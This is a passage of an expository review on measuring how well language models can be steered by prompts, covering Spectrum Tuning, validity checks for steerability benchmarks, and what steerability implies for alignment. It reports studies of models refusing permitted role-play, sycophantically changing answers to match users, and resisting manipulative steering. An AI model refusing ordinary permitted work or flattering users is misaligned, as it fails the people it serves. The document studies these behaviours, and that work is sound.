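Developers usually train assistants on many goals at once, so this one-sided training is weak evidence of how much steerability an ordinary assistant has lost. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the released assistant versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with their base models, the versions from before post-training.

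The researchers distinguish two uses of examples in a prompt, which they call capability elicitation and in-context steerability. Translation is a case of capability elicitation, because a few examples show the model which task the user wants and the model then uses an ability it already has. In-context steerability applies when the task is to predict how a particular person will answer a survey. The examples then contain information the model could not have had before, and the model has to move away from its prior, which is its prediction for people in general, towards what this person is likely to say.

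To measure it, they built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many tasks involve predicting one person's opinions or ratings, and others involve numbers drawn at random from an unknown distribution. The prompt describes the task and gives k examples, and the model predicts the next output. The researchers average two scores over different values of k:

- Accuracy = share of outputs for which the model's most likely answer is correct
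- Loss = −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual output)

Loss can show differences between models that have the same accuracy. Suppose that two models both favour a wrong answer, but one gives the person's real answer a probability of 0.40 and the other gives it 0.02. Both have an accuracy of 0, but their losses are 0.92 and 3.91. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, the accuracy of Gemma 3 fell only from 42.1% in the base model to 40.4% in the assistant, while its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. This means that the typical probability of the person's real answer fell from 22% to less than 2%.

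Across 76 comparisons, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. Two of the seven gains were on predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what assistants learn in post-training. Post-training raised loss in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it raised loss in 11 of 25 comparisons and lowered it in 3.

Sorensen and colleagues then ran the same experiment on eight general-ability tasks. Post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. This rules out the explanation that assistants are just worse at using examples or at reading this kind of prompt, since they should then have done worse on the general tasks too. The researchers also gave each assistant the best of three prompt formats, while each base model got only one, so a poor choice of format is unlikely to explain the drop.

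The same distinction explains why steerability can fall while instruction-following accuracy rises. A request for 200 words without commas draws on abilities the model already has, and post-training makes those abilities easier to elicit. The request doesn't contradict the model's expectations about the user, so a test of such requests, like IFEval, can't show whether the model would change those expectations for an unusual person.

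Averaging over k mixes how good the model's first guess is with how much it learns from the examples. One model might rise steadily from 30% accuracy with one example to 50% with twenty, while another stays at 40% throughout. Their averages would be about the same, but the examples steered only the first model. Plotting the score against k would show the difference. Loss also penalises overconfidence, which can occur even in a model that responds well to examples, so the accuracy results are safer evidence of lost steerability.

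The researchers suggest three possible causes, which they did not test: priors that have become too strong to override, too much training on tasks with a single right answer, and overfitting to particular benchmarks.

### What Spectrum Tuning restored

Sorensen and colleagues also developed Spectrum Tuning, a training method to avoid this loss. It further trains a base model on sequences that contain a task description followed by many example outputs in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs. It has to predict the first output almost entirely from the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible answers. For later outputs, it does best by narrowing the range of answers to fit the examples so far.

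Spectrum Tuning lowered the loss relative to the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons on tasks from sources the models had not trained on. Accuracy stayed the same in 10, rose in 3 and fell in 2. The method therefore mostly preserves the base model's steerability while improving the probabilities it assigns to answers. The tuned models also gave more varied answers. When the prompt contained only a task description, the tuned Gemma produced 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 6.2 for the better of the base and assistant versions.

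However, these models have about the same general ability as a base model, which is less than an assistant has. They also often missed precise requirements in chat requests, such as answering in five words. This method alone can't yet give developers both its benefits and the abilities of an assistant.

One variation applied Spectrum tuning to the assistants instead of the base models. Before the tuning, the assistants' average multiple-choice loss was 2.62 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models. Afterwards it was 1.08 times, slightly better than the base models' 1.19. As with recognition training, much of what the models lost in post-training seems recoverable.

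### An order for diagnosis

When a model scores low, an evaluator can first check whether the prompt was unclear, since that is the easiest explanation to test, by repeating the test with several wordings. Kim and colleagues did this and found that models rejected conformity only when the prompt spelled out what it involved. The evaluator can also vary the point of view. Lee and colleagues found that models were generally easier to steer when the question concerned a third party's decision, although some values, such as safety, were easier to steer in the first person. Adding detail helps only if the model can use it. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that some models treated short and rich persona descriptions alike in political tests, probably because the models were too limited to apply the detail.

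If no wording works, the next step is to test whether the model can recognise each view, preferably with wording that differs from the steering prompt and with separate results for each side. A model that scores at chance probably can't tell the two views apart. A model that is right about its favoured view but wrong about the other is probably giving its default answer, and the evaluator should repeat the test with free-text answers before concluding that the model can't recognise the other view.

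If the model does recognise the view, the evaluator should check its replies for refusals and evasions. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) tested whether models evaded steering towards political positions by answering neutrally. The models chose the neutral option in 37.93% of answers by default but in only 1.92% under one of the steering prompts, so hedging can't explain weak steering in that test.

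A refusal is harder to interpret, because it can also come from a lack of ability. Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, asked two small models to answer political questions as a liberal or a conservative. Llama 3.1 8B often refused the conservative role, while Gemma 2 9B took on both. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features, Kabir found that a political statement activated on average 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. Switching off 71 of Gemma's political features made it refuse much more often, frequently with the standard phrases of safety training.

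This shows that damage to a model's political concepts can produce refusals that look like policy. It doesn't show that Llama's refusals have this cause, since the autoencoder for Llama was built for its base version and two models are too few to link features with refusals in general. Switching off the same number of unrelated features would show whether any damage has this effect. An evaluator can also ask a refusing model to describe the view or summarise the arguments for it. A good summary followed by a refusal to play the role suggests unwillingness rather than inability.

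When a model doesn't refuse, best-of-N sampling can show that it is able to produce the behaviour but rarely does. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had Olmo 3 7B write six replies to people who had asked for advice on Reddit. They checked whether any reply took a constructive version of the approach that a human adviser had chosen. At least one did in 97.2% of the cases that called for support, but in only 7.9% of those that called for a challenge. When the prompt included guidance drawn from the human reply, the rate for challenges roughly tripled, to between 21% and 24% on a matched set. The model could therefore challenge people constructively, but six attempts usually didn't produce such a challenge, even with guidance.

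The last step is to give the base model the same test. If it follows the steering and the assistant doesn't, post-training is the likely cause, and testing the stages in between can show where the change happened. For Olmo, Kumar and colleagues found that the share of supportive, reassuring replies rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after training on example answers, and to 74.0% by the end of post-training. The base model varied its approach more, but its choices agreed with the human adviser's hardly more often than chance.

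A base model is also not always the right standard. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 pairs of base models and assistants predicted the spread of people's answers to a question. Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered them where people were most divided. Comparing an assistant with its base model can therefore give opposite results on the two kinds of question. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), assistants followed false statements in the prompt less often than their base models did, and more often declined to give either answer. A steerability score would count this as a loss, although ignoring an unsupported false statement is usually the right response. Developers rarely release the base versions of closed models, so outsiders often can't make the comparison.

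## Checking that a steerability score is valid and reliable

A surprising score can be caused by the test rather than the model. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. An evaluator can check for both by changing one feature of the test at a time, starting with the easiest to change, and seeing whether the score stays about the same.

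### Answer format

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but a model may answer differently when it can write freely. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* using the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 political propositions with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Unless the prompt insisted on a valid answer, even the most compliant of the ten models they tested gave none for about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of the invalid answers, 63% presented arguments for both sides. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had forced the models to choose an answer.

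GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B then wrote freely about the same propositions, for example in a blog post that takes a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition, so the change of format pushed answers toward disagreement instead of just adding noise.

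These models are long obsolete, and the study measured default opinions, not steering. But the same effect can distort a steerability score if the default and steered answers come in different formats. Using one format for both removes any shift that affects both equally. It doesn't help if the format changes how well the steering works. This happened with the Llama 3.1 models that Dierking and colleagues tested, whose answers didn't reflect the requested view in multiple choice but still leaned towards it in free text.

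The problem also affects newer models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested models with direct statements about typical assistant habits, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and with short scenarios about the same habits. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07). *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) found that when models were given personas in multiple-choice tasks, the format of the prompt changed their answers more than the temperature did, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

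Forced choice is still practical for large studies. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) covers millions of responses across personas and prompts, and collecting them all as free text would have taken too much computation. One compromise is to run the full test as multiple choice, repeat a random tenth of the questions in free text, and report how often the two formats agree on the direction of the answer.

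### Option order and a leaning towards yes or no

An evaluator can cancel out a preference for the first answer by showing the options in every order, or in random order if there are too many, as Dierking and colleagues did. The order of the questions can matter too. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave each persona the same questionnaire five times in shuffled order and used the median score for each trait. Huang and colleagues also checked whether an agent that always took the first option could pass a task, and sent any task it could pass back to its author.

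Yes/no questions introduce a further bias. People tend to agree with whatever a survey states, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for the same tendency, using classification tasks on legal texts. Braun asked each question as a choice between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", and then as a yes/no question, such as whether the clause is valid. In English, the models answered "no" between 31% and 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent label, such as "void". They therefore leaned towards rejecting the statement, the opposite of the human tendency. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

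Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, because most of them also said it often when asked whether they disagreed, but the published counts suggest that they tend to reject the statement instead. A consistent model would answer "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" as often as it had chosen "valid" before. Across the English tasks, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first label 2,915 times but said "no" to the "disagree" version only 1,390 times, and the other four models also said "no" less often than they had chosen the first label. All five rejected the statement more often in every yes/no wording, although the double negative may have confused them.

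Mixing statements for and against a trait, as Miehling and colleagues do, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model accepts half of each kind of statement by default, so 50% of its answers fit the trait. When steered, it accepts 80% of the statements that express the trait and 20% of the opposed ones, so 80% of its answers fit. Now suppose a bias towards "no" changes a quarter of the model's "yes" answers to "no". The default stays at 50%, but the steered model accepts only 60% and 15%, so (60 + 85)/2 = 72.5% of its answers fit. The measured shift shrinks from 30 points to 22.5, although the steering worked equally well. Evaluators should therefore also report the overall share of "yes" answers, which falls from 50% to 37.5% in this example.

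### Rewording the question and the instruction

A score from a single prompt may depend on one or two words. Röttger and colleagues introduced their multiple-choice questions with ten phrasings that meant the same thing, such as asking for the model's "view" or its "thoughts". GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 propositions under some phrasings and disagreed with them under others, and Mistral did the same with 14. Each model's overall political position differed more between two of the phrasings than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions differ on the same test. When the models answered in free text, they still switched sides on 13 and 10 propositions respectively.

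Evaluators can also check whether a steerability score depends on how the steering instruction is worded. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models an agreeable persona, using three wordings from earlier research. All three made the models describe themselves as much more agreeable, but their effect on how readily the models gave in to a user's opinion ranged from none to a small, statistically significant increase. An evaluator who used only one wording could therefore have reported an effect or no effect, depending on which one they chose.

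The wordings are a sample, just like the probe questions, and asking more questions doesn't make up for using too few wordings. Suppose two hypothetical models have the following steerability indices with five wordings of the same persona:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Model K | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

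Model J scores higher on average, but an evaluator who tested only the second or fourth wording would rank K first. Users who write their own prompts can also expect more consistent results from K.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim et al., 2026) used far more wordings. It combined five prompt templates with 100 versions of each value's definition and drew one of the 500 resulting prompts at random for each query. This averages out the effect of wording. To measure that effect, an evaluator must also record which prompt produced each answer.

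### Agreement between judges and people

An LLM judge's agreement with people depends on how hard the sample is, so it may be high in one check and low in another. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that two people agreed with the judge on 93% and 97% of 30 pairs of texts. In each pair, the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70, so the check gives little evidence about close cases. The judge that Röttger and colleagues used for free text matched 199 of 200 human labels, but 79% of those labels were "disagree", so a judge that always answered "disagree" would have matched 79% of them.

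Correlations vary for similar reasons. *PERSONA* (2026), which steers a model's personality through its activations, reports an average correlation of 0.91 between its LLM judge and three experts. Contreras had 151 people and three LLM judges rate ordinary answers from 25 models, and found an average correlation of 0.51.

The judges in the second study aren't necessarily worse, because the correlation also depends on how much the texts differ. Suppose a judge's scores equal the human scores plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the texts differ widely and the human scores have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 2/√(2² + 1²) = 0.89. If the texts are more alike and the standard deviation is 0.6, the same judge's correlation is 0.6/√(0.6² + 1²) = 0.51. The human ratings in Contreras' study were also noisy, which limited any judge's correlation to between 0.55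 and 0.78, depending on the quality being rated.

A judge can also respond to the wrong feature. In Contreras' study, people and judges scored verbosity, meaning unrequested additions such as disclaimers and offers of further help. The judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's scores. Using these judges to test whether a prompt reduces such additions would largely measure length.

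*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) treats small differences in a judge's numerical scores as unreliable, so it uses only three broad categories. Even this coarse filter had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.82, meaning that people disagreed with about a fifth of the judge's selections and the judge missed about a fifth of the texts it should have selected.

The validation sample should contain the same mix of texts as the main test, including mild and ambiguous ones. Evaluators should report the judge's errors separately for default and steered responses. If the judge overrates only the steered responses, the error biases the steerability score, but overall agreement can still look good.

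Tasks that a program can score provide an independent check on a model judge. This is useful for AgentPersonaBench because its main judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, is also one of the tested models. GPT-6 Sol led GPT-6 Luna by 17.7 points on tasks scored only by rules and by 11.4 points on tasks scored only by the judge. The two models rank in the same order under both methods, but the tasks differ too much to compare the sizes of the gaps.

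### Judges that reward caricature

Many judges rate how strongly a text expresses a trait, so the highest score goes to the most extreme text, which may be a caricature. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* notes that explicit instructions can make responses less natural and exaggerate the requested value. For example, a model steered towards tradition might mention its ancestors in every sentence when a user asks whether to move for a job. A judge that rates strength would score this above the answer of a real person who values tradition and would rather stay near family. A steerability index has the same weakness, because it counts more movement as more steerability.

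To detect caricature, an evaluator can have the judge score texts by real people who hold the value. If the steered model's texts regularly score higher than nearly all of these, the model is probably exaggerating. The evaluator can also ask the judge whether a person with this trait would plausibly write the text in this situation. Steered answers that keep repeating the same few value words are also worth checking, because *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* traces part of the variety in a model's wording to activations that are specific to unprompted values.

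### Whether a persona changes what the model does

Han and colleagues tested whether personas that change questionnaire answers also change behaviour. They gave personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology to 12 models, from the small Qwen2.5 1.5B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a contrary opinion from the user, and was scored on whether it changed its answer to match. In the risk task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad cards lost them. The researchers expected, from studies of people, that an agreeable persona would increase sycophancy and a self-controlled persona would reduce risk-taking.

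They then calculated how well each measure predicts whether the model's prompt contained the persona. A score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that it did by e^β. For self-reported agreeableness, β was 3.95, so the odds rose about 52-fold. For sycophancy, β was 0.03, so the odds rose by a factor of only 1.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The self-controlled persona also changed the questionnaire answers but had no detectable effect on the card game.

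The choice of tasks may partly explain this. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by the same group (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), broad personality traits predict specific acts only weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. So an agreeable persona that sticks to its moral view is not clearly out of character.

The follow-up asked 11 models more specific questions, such as how carefully they intended to turn over cards in the game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, while broad traits predicted almost nothing. In separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy, probably because the earlier answers were no longer in the model's context. Persona prompts made the questionnaire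 answers more consistent between conversations but did not make behaviour match them. Evaluators should therefore run the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, because a questionnaire in the same conversation can itself steer the model.

Zhang and colleagues got a more favourable result with personas based on real chats and on well-known people and characters. Each persona filled in a questionnaire, chose what it would do in 30 situations and answered 18 open questions in writing. Across three datasets, the questionnaire scores correlated on average at 0.69 to 0.80 with the choices and 0.59 to 0.71 with the written answers. But all three parts covered the same six traits, and choosing a hypothetical action is closer to self-description than carrying it out is.

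A correlation also ignores how large the changes are. If three personas rate themselves 1, 3 and 5 on assertiveness and their written answers score 2.5, 3 and 3.5, the correlation is perfect, even though the scores for the written answers vary only a quarter as much as the self-ratings. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a concordance coefficient, which is lowered by differences in average and spread and would be 0.47 in this example. In their study, the coefficient for the written answers was between 0.42 and 0.59.

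A questionnaire can overstate how well a model has been steered if its questions resemble the persona description. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models write personas from questionnaire scores and found that the descriptions closely mirrored some of the questions. If a model is then given one of these personas and answers the same questionnaire, its score partly reflects its ability to repeat the prompt.

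Even without personas, a model's consistent description of itself is weak evidence of how it behaves. Contreras gave each model the same 300 questions 30 times, and the scores barely varied between repetitions, so the questionnaire was highly reliable. But it was not a valid measure of behaviour, because the scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of the same models' answers to ordinary requests.

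Current models do better when the persona directly determines the action. Huang and colleagues compared how models handled 140 errands in several settings. GPT-6 Astra passed 119 errands when they were posed as questionnaires, but failed 17 of those (14%) in a desktop program. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna passed 120 as questionnaires and failed 37 of those (31%) in the program. Some of these failures may come from trouble operating the program. The results probably differ from those in *The Personality Illusion* because of the tasks as well as the newer models. An agreeable person can still disagree, but a vegan who orders meat is no longer acting as a vegan. Evaluators should therefore test actions that the persona clearly determines.

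### Whether different tests rank models alike

Two tests of the same quantity should rank models in roughly the same order, and the settings of AgentPersonaBench mostly do. Its published pass rates give a rank correlation of about 0.8 between questionnaires and websites and about 0.7 between questionnaires and chats. Individual models can still rank differently across settings. GPT-6 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on questionnaires (86.7% to 83.3%) but trailed it by 7 to 9 points in each of the other three settings. One version of DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked fourth of 20 on questionnaires but in the bottom third in chats.

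The IBM benchmark, the value tests of Kim and colleagues, and AgentPersonaBench have no model in common, so we can't tell from their published rankings whether the benchmarks agree. Finding out would require running all three on the same versions of many models. Ten would be too few, because an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.86. Without such a comparison, a ranking from one benchmark is evidence about that benchmark's tasks rather than about steerability in general.

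### Sampling error

A test uses only some of the questions it could have asked, and another selection would give a somewhat different score. For n independent yes/no answers, of which a share p fit the target, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 50 answers and p = 0.5, the margin is 14 percentage points. For the difference between two samples of this size, such as a default and a steered run with different questions, the margin is √2 times as large, or about 20 points. Model C's share of trait-consistent answers rose from 0.70 to 0.85. With 50 answers in each run, the margin for this difference would be 16 points, so the model's upward index of 0.15 could be due to chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

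The formula assumes that every answer adds new information. For each trait, Miehling and colleagues drew 50 statements per trial from a pool of 400 and averaged five trials to get the unsteered model's default score. The five trials produce 250 answers but cover only about 190 different statements, because some statements are drawn in more than one trial. The benchmark records whichever of "yes" and "no" is more probable, so an unsteered model answers a repeated statement the same way each time, and the repeated answers add no information.

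When answers to the same statement are similar but not identical, an evaluator can estimate how many independent answers they are worth. If each statement comes up m times and the answers to the same statement have a correlation of ρ:

effective number = number of answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 statements five times each, and the correlation between answers to the same statement (ρ) is 0.8. The 250 answers then carry about as much information as 250/(1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 60 independent ones. The margin of error for a score of 50% is about 13 points, compared with 6 points for 250 independent answers. Adding new statements would have reduced the margin much more than repeating the same ones.

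Questions about the same persona are similarly related. Huang and colleagues' 140 errands involve only 44 personas, so they used a bootstrap, in which a program draws personas at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result 10,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of these results. GPT-6 Astra scored 5 points higher on questionnaires than in the desktop program, but the interval for this gap ran from −4.0 to 15.4, so it could be due to chance.

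Using the same questions with and without steering usually reduces the margin, because hard questions then lower both scores equally. Suppose 25 of 50 answers fit the target by default and 34 do when steered, a rise of 18 points. With different questions in each run, the 95% interval would be −1 to 37 points, which includes zero. With the same questions, the evaluator can count changes. If 11 answers changed towards the target and 2 changed away from it, the standard error is:

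√(11 + 2 − (11 − 2)²/50) / 50 = 0.067

This gives an interval of 5 to 31 points, so the steering probably had an effect. Pairing helps less if many answers change in both directions.

Testing many traits and models also produces false discoveries. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated 88 correlations between broad traits and behaviour, and 3 were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 4 or so expected by chance. Reporting only those 3 would have been misleading.

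Incomplete runs can affect a score as much as sampling error. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 68.2% of the 487 AgentPersonaBench chats that produced a score, or 59.2% of all 561 attempts if incomplete ones count as failures. The first figure better measures how well the model follows a persona, and the second better predicts how often a user gets what they want.

### What a report should state

Published studies don't always include the information needed for these checks. Eight of the twelve that Röttger and colleagues reviewed did not report settings such as temperature. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) leaves out variation across runs, random seeds and paraphrases, but states this openly, so readers know to treat its results as single estimates. A report of a steerability measurement should state:

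- The default behaviour, from the same questions in the same format and, for long conversations, at the same point.
- The results in both directions, or for several alternative targets if the behaviour has no opposite.
- The controls, including the score for random answers, the results without a conflicting instruction, and the numbers of refusals, copied texts and failed runs.
- The full wording of the steering instructions and questions, with the spread of scores across several wordings.
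- How the scorer works and, for an LLM judge, which model it is and how often it agrees with people on default and steered responses.
- The spread over repeated runs, with the number of different questions and personas and an interval that accounts for repetition.
- The results by category, such as trait, value, group or type of rule, since an average can hide a complete failure in one of them.
- The exact model version, its settings and the date of the test. Two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 60.9% and 68.0% on AgentPersonaBench, a difference that the name alone would hide.

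## What a high steerability score says about alignment

Even a valid and reliable steerability score can leave it unclear whether a model is aligned. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes AI alignment as ensuring that a system works with human intentions and values. Steerability tests measure part of this, namely how well a model carries out the intentions expressed in a prompt. Researchers disagree about what a high score implies for the rest of alignment.

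### Steering, aligning and complying

According to Miehling and colleagues, much of the research community uses "steering" and "aligning" interchangeably. This is reasonable if an aligned model is one that does what its developer or user wants, since developers and users express what they want through steering instructions. Miehling and colleagues distinguish the two terms and define steerability as the extent to which someone can align a model along a given dimension. By this definition, a very steerable model is as easy to align with bad aims as with good ones.

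Pluralists value steerability because people have different outlooks. Sorensen and colleagues argue that if developers align a model so heavily with one outlook that nobody can steer it to another, the model is of little use to people who don't share that outlook. They favour models that users can align with many attributes, but only "within an acceptable range", and give hate speech as an example of something a developer may want to exclude.

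Dierking and colleagues divide alignment into the normative problem of choosing and justifying the principles that should govern a system, and the technical problem of making the system follow them. Steerability belongs to the technical problem. They note that if a model were perfectly steerable, many alignment problems would become problems of supplying the right context, such as who the user is or which of a company's rules applies.

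They nevertheless call steerability "necessary but not sufficient for alignment", because in most uses nobody tells the model which principle applies. For example, a user may ask for help writing a reference letter for a likeable but unreliable former employee. Honesty, loyalty and fairness to the next employer all matter, but the prompt mentions none of them. A steerability test that names the principle doesn't measure whether the model can recognise and weigh these considerations.

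The claim that steerability is necessary fits general assistants best. A program that ranks emergency calls by a fixed medical protocol may serve patients better if callers can't change its priorities, but its developers still need to be able to correct it. Hoscilowicz (2026) similarly argues in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* that safety requires the people responsible for a system to be able to reliably make it stop or refuse.

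Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, want researchers to test steerability as one part of moral competence. They surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgements with reference answers, 10 checked whether a judgement was at least reasonable, and only 13 tested steerability, each with its own method. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar consider matching a reference answer the wrong goal because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. They would rather test whether a model avoids unreasonable verdicts and whether the people it acts for can steer it within commonsense bounds. They also expect a reasonable agent to justify its verdicts, treat similar cases alike and make only understandable mistakes, so steerability alone would not be enough for a good assessment.

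Others object that a high score shows only compliance with whoever writes the prompt. Julia Haas and colleagues made a related argument about moral advice in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," said Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper. A steered model might likewise argue like a Kantian because it has learned from many Kantian texts what such arguments look like, without being able to tell which features of a new case matter to a Kantian.

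In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar defines an aligned agent as one that responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it. He notes that an agent can have the ability to recognise and understand reasons without the disposition to act on them, and vice versa. Under his definition, an instruction is one reason among several. An aligned model would usually follow it, but would sometimes have a better reason not to.

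### What the score is evidence for

This disagreement is partly about definitions, but an evaluator can also treat it as a question of evidence. A test result favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose a model is either aligned, merely compliant (it follows any instruction) or rigid (it keeps to its default). On a test with harmless targets, an aligned or merely compliant model would score high with probability 0.9, and a rigid model with probability 0.2. Before the test, the evaluator considers the aligned and compliant kinds equally likely, and the rigid kind half as likely as either.

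| | Aligned | Compliant | Rigid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| After a high score | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| After a low score | 17% | 17% | 67% |

Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a high score gives 0.36 for aligned, 0.36 for compliant and 0.04 for rigid. Dividing each by their sum, 0.76, gives the updated probabilities. The probability that the model is aligned rises from 40% to 47%, but only because the model is less likely to be rigid. It is still as likely to be compliant as aligned, and adding more personas or questions doesn't change this as long as aligned and compliant models do equally well on them.

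The result also depends on the targets. Some steerability tests ask a model to become callous or manipulative, and an aligned model might refuse. If an aligned model had only a 0.5 chance of a high score on such a test, a high score would lower the probability that the model is aligned from 40% to 33% and raise the probability that it is merely compliant to 60%. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But anyone who cites a high score as evidence of alignment is assuming that a compliant model would be less likely to get one, and should explain why.

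### What a low score shows

A low score can count against alignment more directly than a high score can support it. A model that serves the public fails the condition that Dierking and colleagues consider necessary for alignment if users can't get it to take their side of an ordinary disagreement, such as whether to plan a holiday in detail. A low score shows this only if the evaluator has ruled out faults in the test, such as an unclear prompt.

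The reason for a low score matters too. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 scored low partly because it refused to play people who reject benevolence. Whether that refusal was a fault depends on why the model was asked to play the role, which can't be determined from the score. A low score also doesn't show that the model's default values are bad. A rigid model with decent defaults may treat most users well and fail only those who want something else.

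A low persona score is also weak evidence about whether developers can control a model. A model that won't adopt a user's politics may still stop a task when told to. Persona tests don't include instructions to stop, refuse or hand over a decision, so an evaluator interested in control has to test those separately.

### When movement is the wrong result

A high score on a persona test means the model changed its behavior, while a high score on a hierarchy test means it did not, so averaging the two scores would make no sense.

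The persona index has a similar sign problem within a single test, because it counts movement in either direction as steerability. If the scale for the hypothetical model C measured agreeableness, it would score 0.15 for becoming kinder and 0.40 for becoming more hostile.

An average over many traits can hide the difference altogether. Suppose a test has 16 harmless targets and 16 harmful ones:

| | Index on harmless targets | Index on harmful targets | Average |
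|---|---|---|---|
| Model L | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Model M | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model N | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Most people would want model L and nobody would want model N, but all three have the same average.

Some researchers read the same kind of shift as a weakness. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) measured how much models' support for limiting human rights shifted between a prompt that favoured government power and one that favoured individual rights. The paper interprets a larger shift as greater "susceptibility to prompt-based manipulation". Gemma 3 27B shifted a lot in English, Romanian and Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted steering in English, but its answers in the other languages varied much more with the prompt. It is therefore doubtful that the resistance came from a judgement about rights, since whether a government may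 restrict them doesn't depend on the language of the question.

An evaluator can reduce the sign problem by deciding before the test whether the model should move towards each target, should resist it or may do either, and then reporting the three groups separately. The name of a trait is not enough to decide this, because a novelist may have a good reason to ask for a cruel character, but the same instruction would be indefensible in the system prompt of a bereavement helpline.

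### Selectivity

One way to combine the two demands is to measure how well a model distinguishes between requests it should follow and requests it shouldn't:

selectivity = share of legitimate steering followed − share of illegitimate steering followed

The measure serves here as an illustration, since steerability benchmarks don't report it, and the numbers for the two models below are invented.

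| | Legitimate steering followed | Illegitimate steering followed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 95% | 60% | 0.35 |
| Model Q | 85% | 5% | 0.80 |

Model P is more steerable on both kinds of request, but Model Q is far more selective. A model that followed every request would get a poor score of 1 − 1 = 0, and so would one that followed none.

Selectivity weights legitimate and illegitimate requests equally, which may not suit a particular use. If only 1% of requests are illegitimate, P responds correctly to 94% of all requests (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.40) and Q to 85%. Q is then the better choice only if following an illegitimate request does at least 18 times as much harm as ignoring a legitimate one. That ratio is plausible for an assistant with access to bank accounts, but not for one that suggests titles for poems. Evaluators should therefore publish both shares and the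 difference, so that readers can apply their own weights.

Testing whether a model resists illegitimate requests also provides evidence about whether it is aligned. Suppose the model that got a high score in the earlier example then takes such a test. An aligned model passes with a probability of 0.8, a compliant one with 0.2 and a rigid one with 0.9. If the results of the two tests are otherwise independent, passing both raises the probability that the model is aligned to 73%, and lowers the probability that it is compliant to 18% and that it is rigid to 9%. The second test alone would leave a 31% chance that the model is rigid, so the evaluator needs both.

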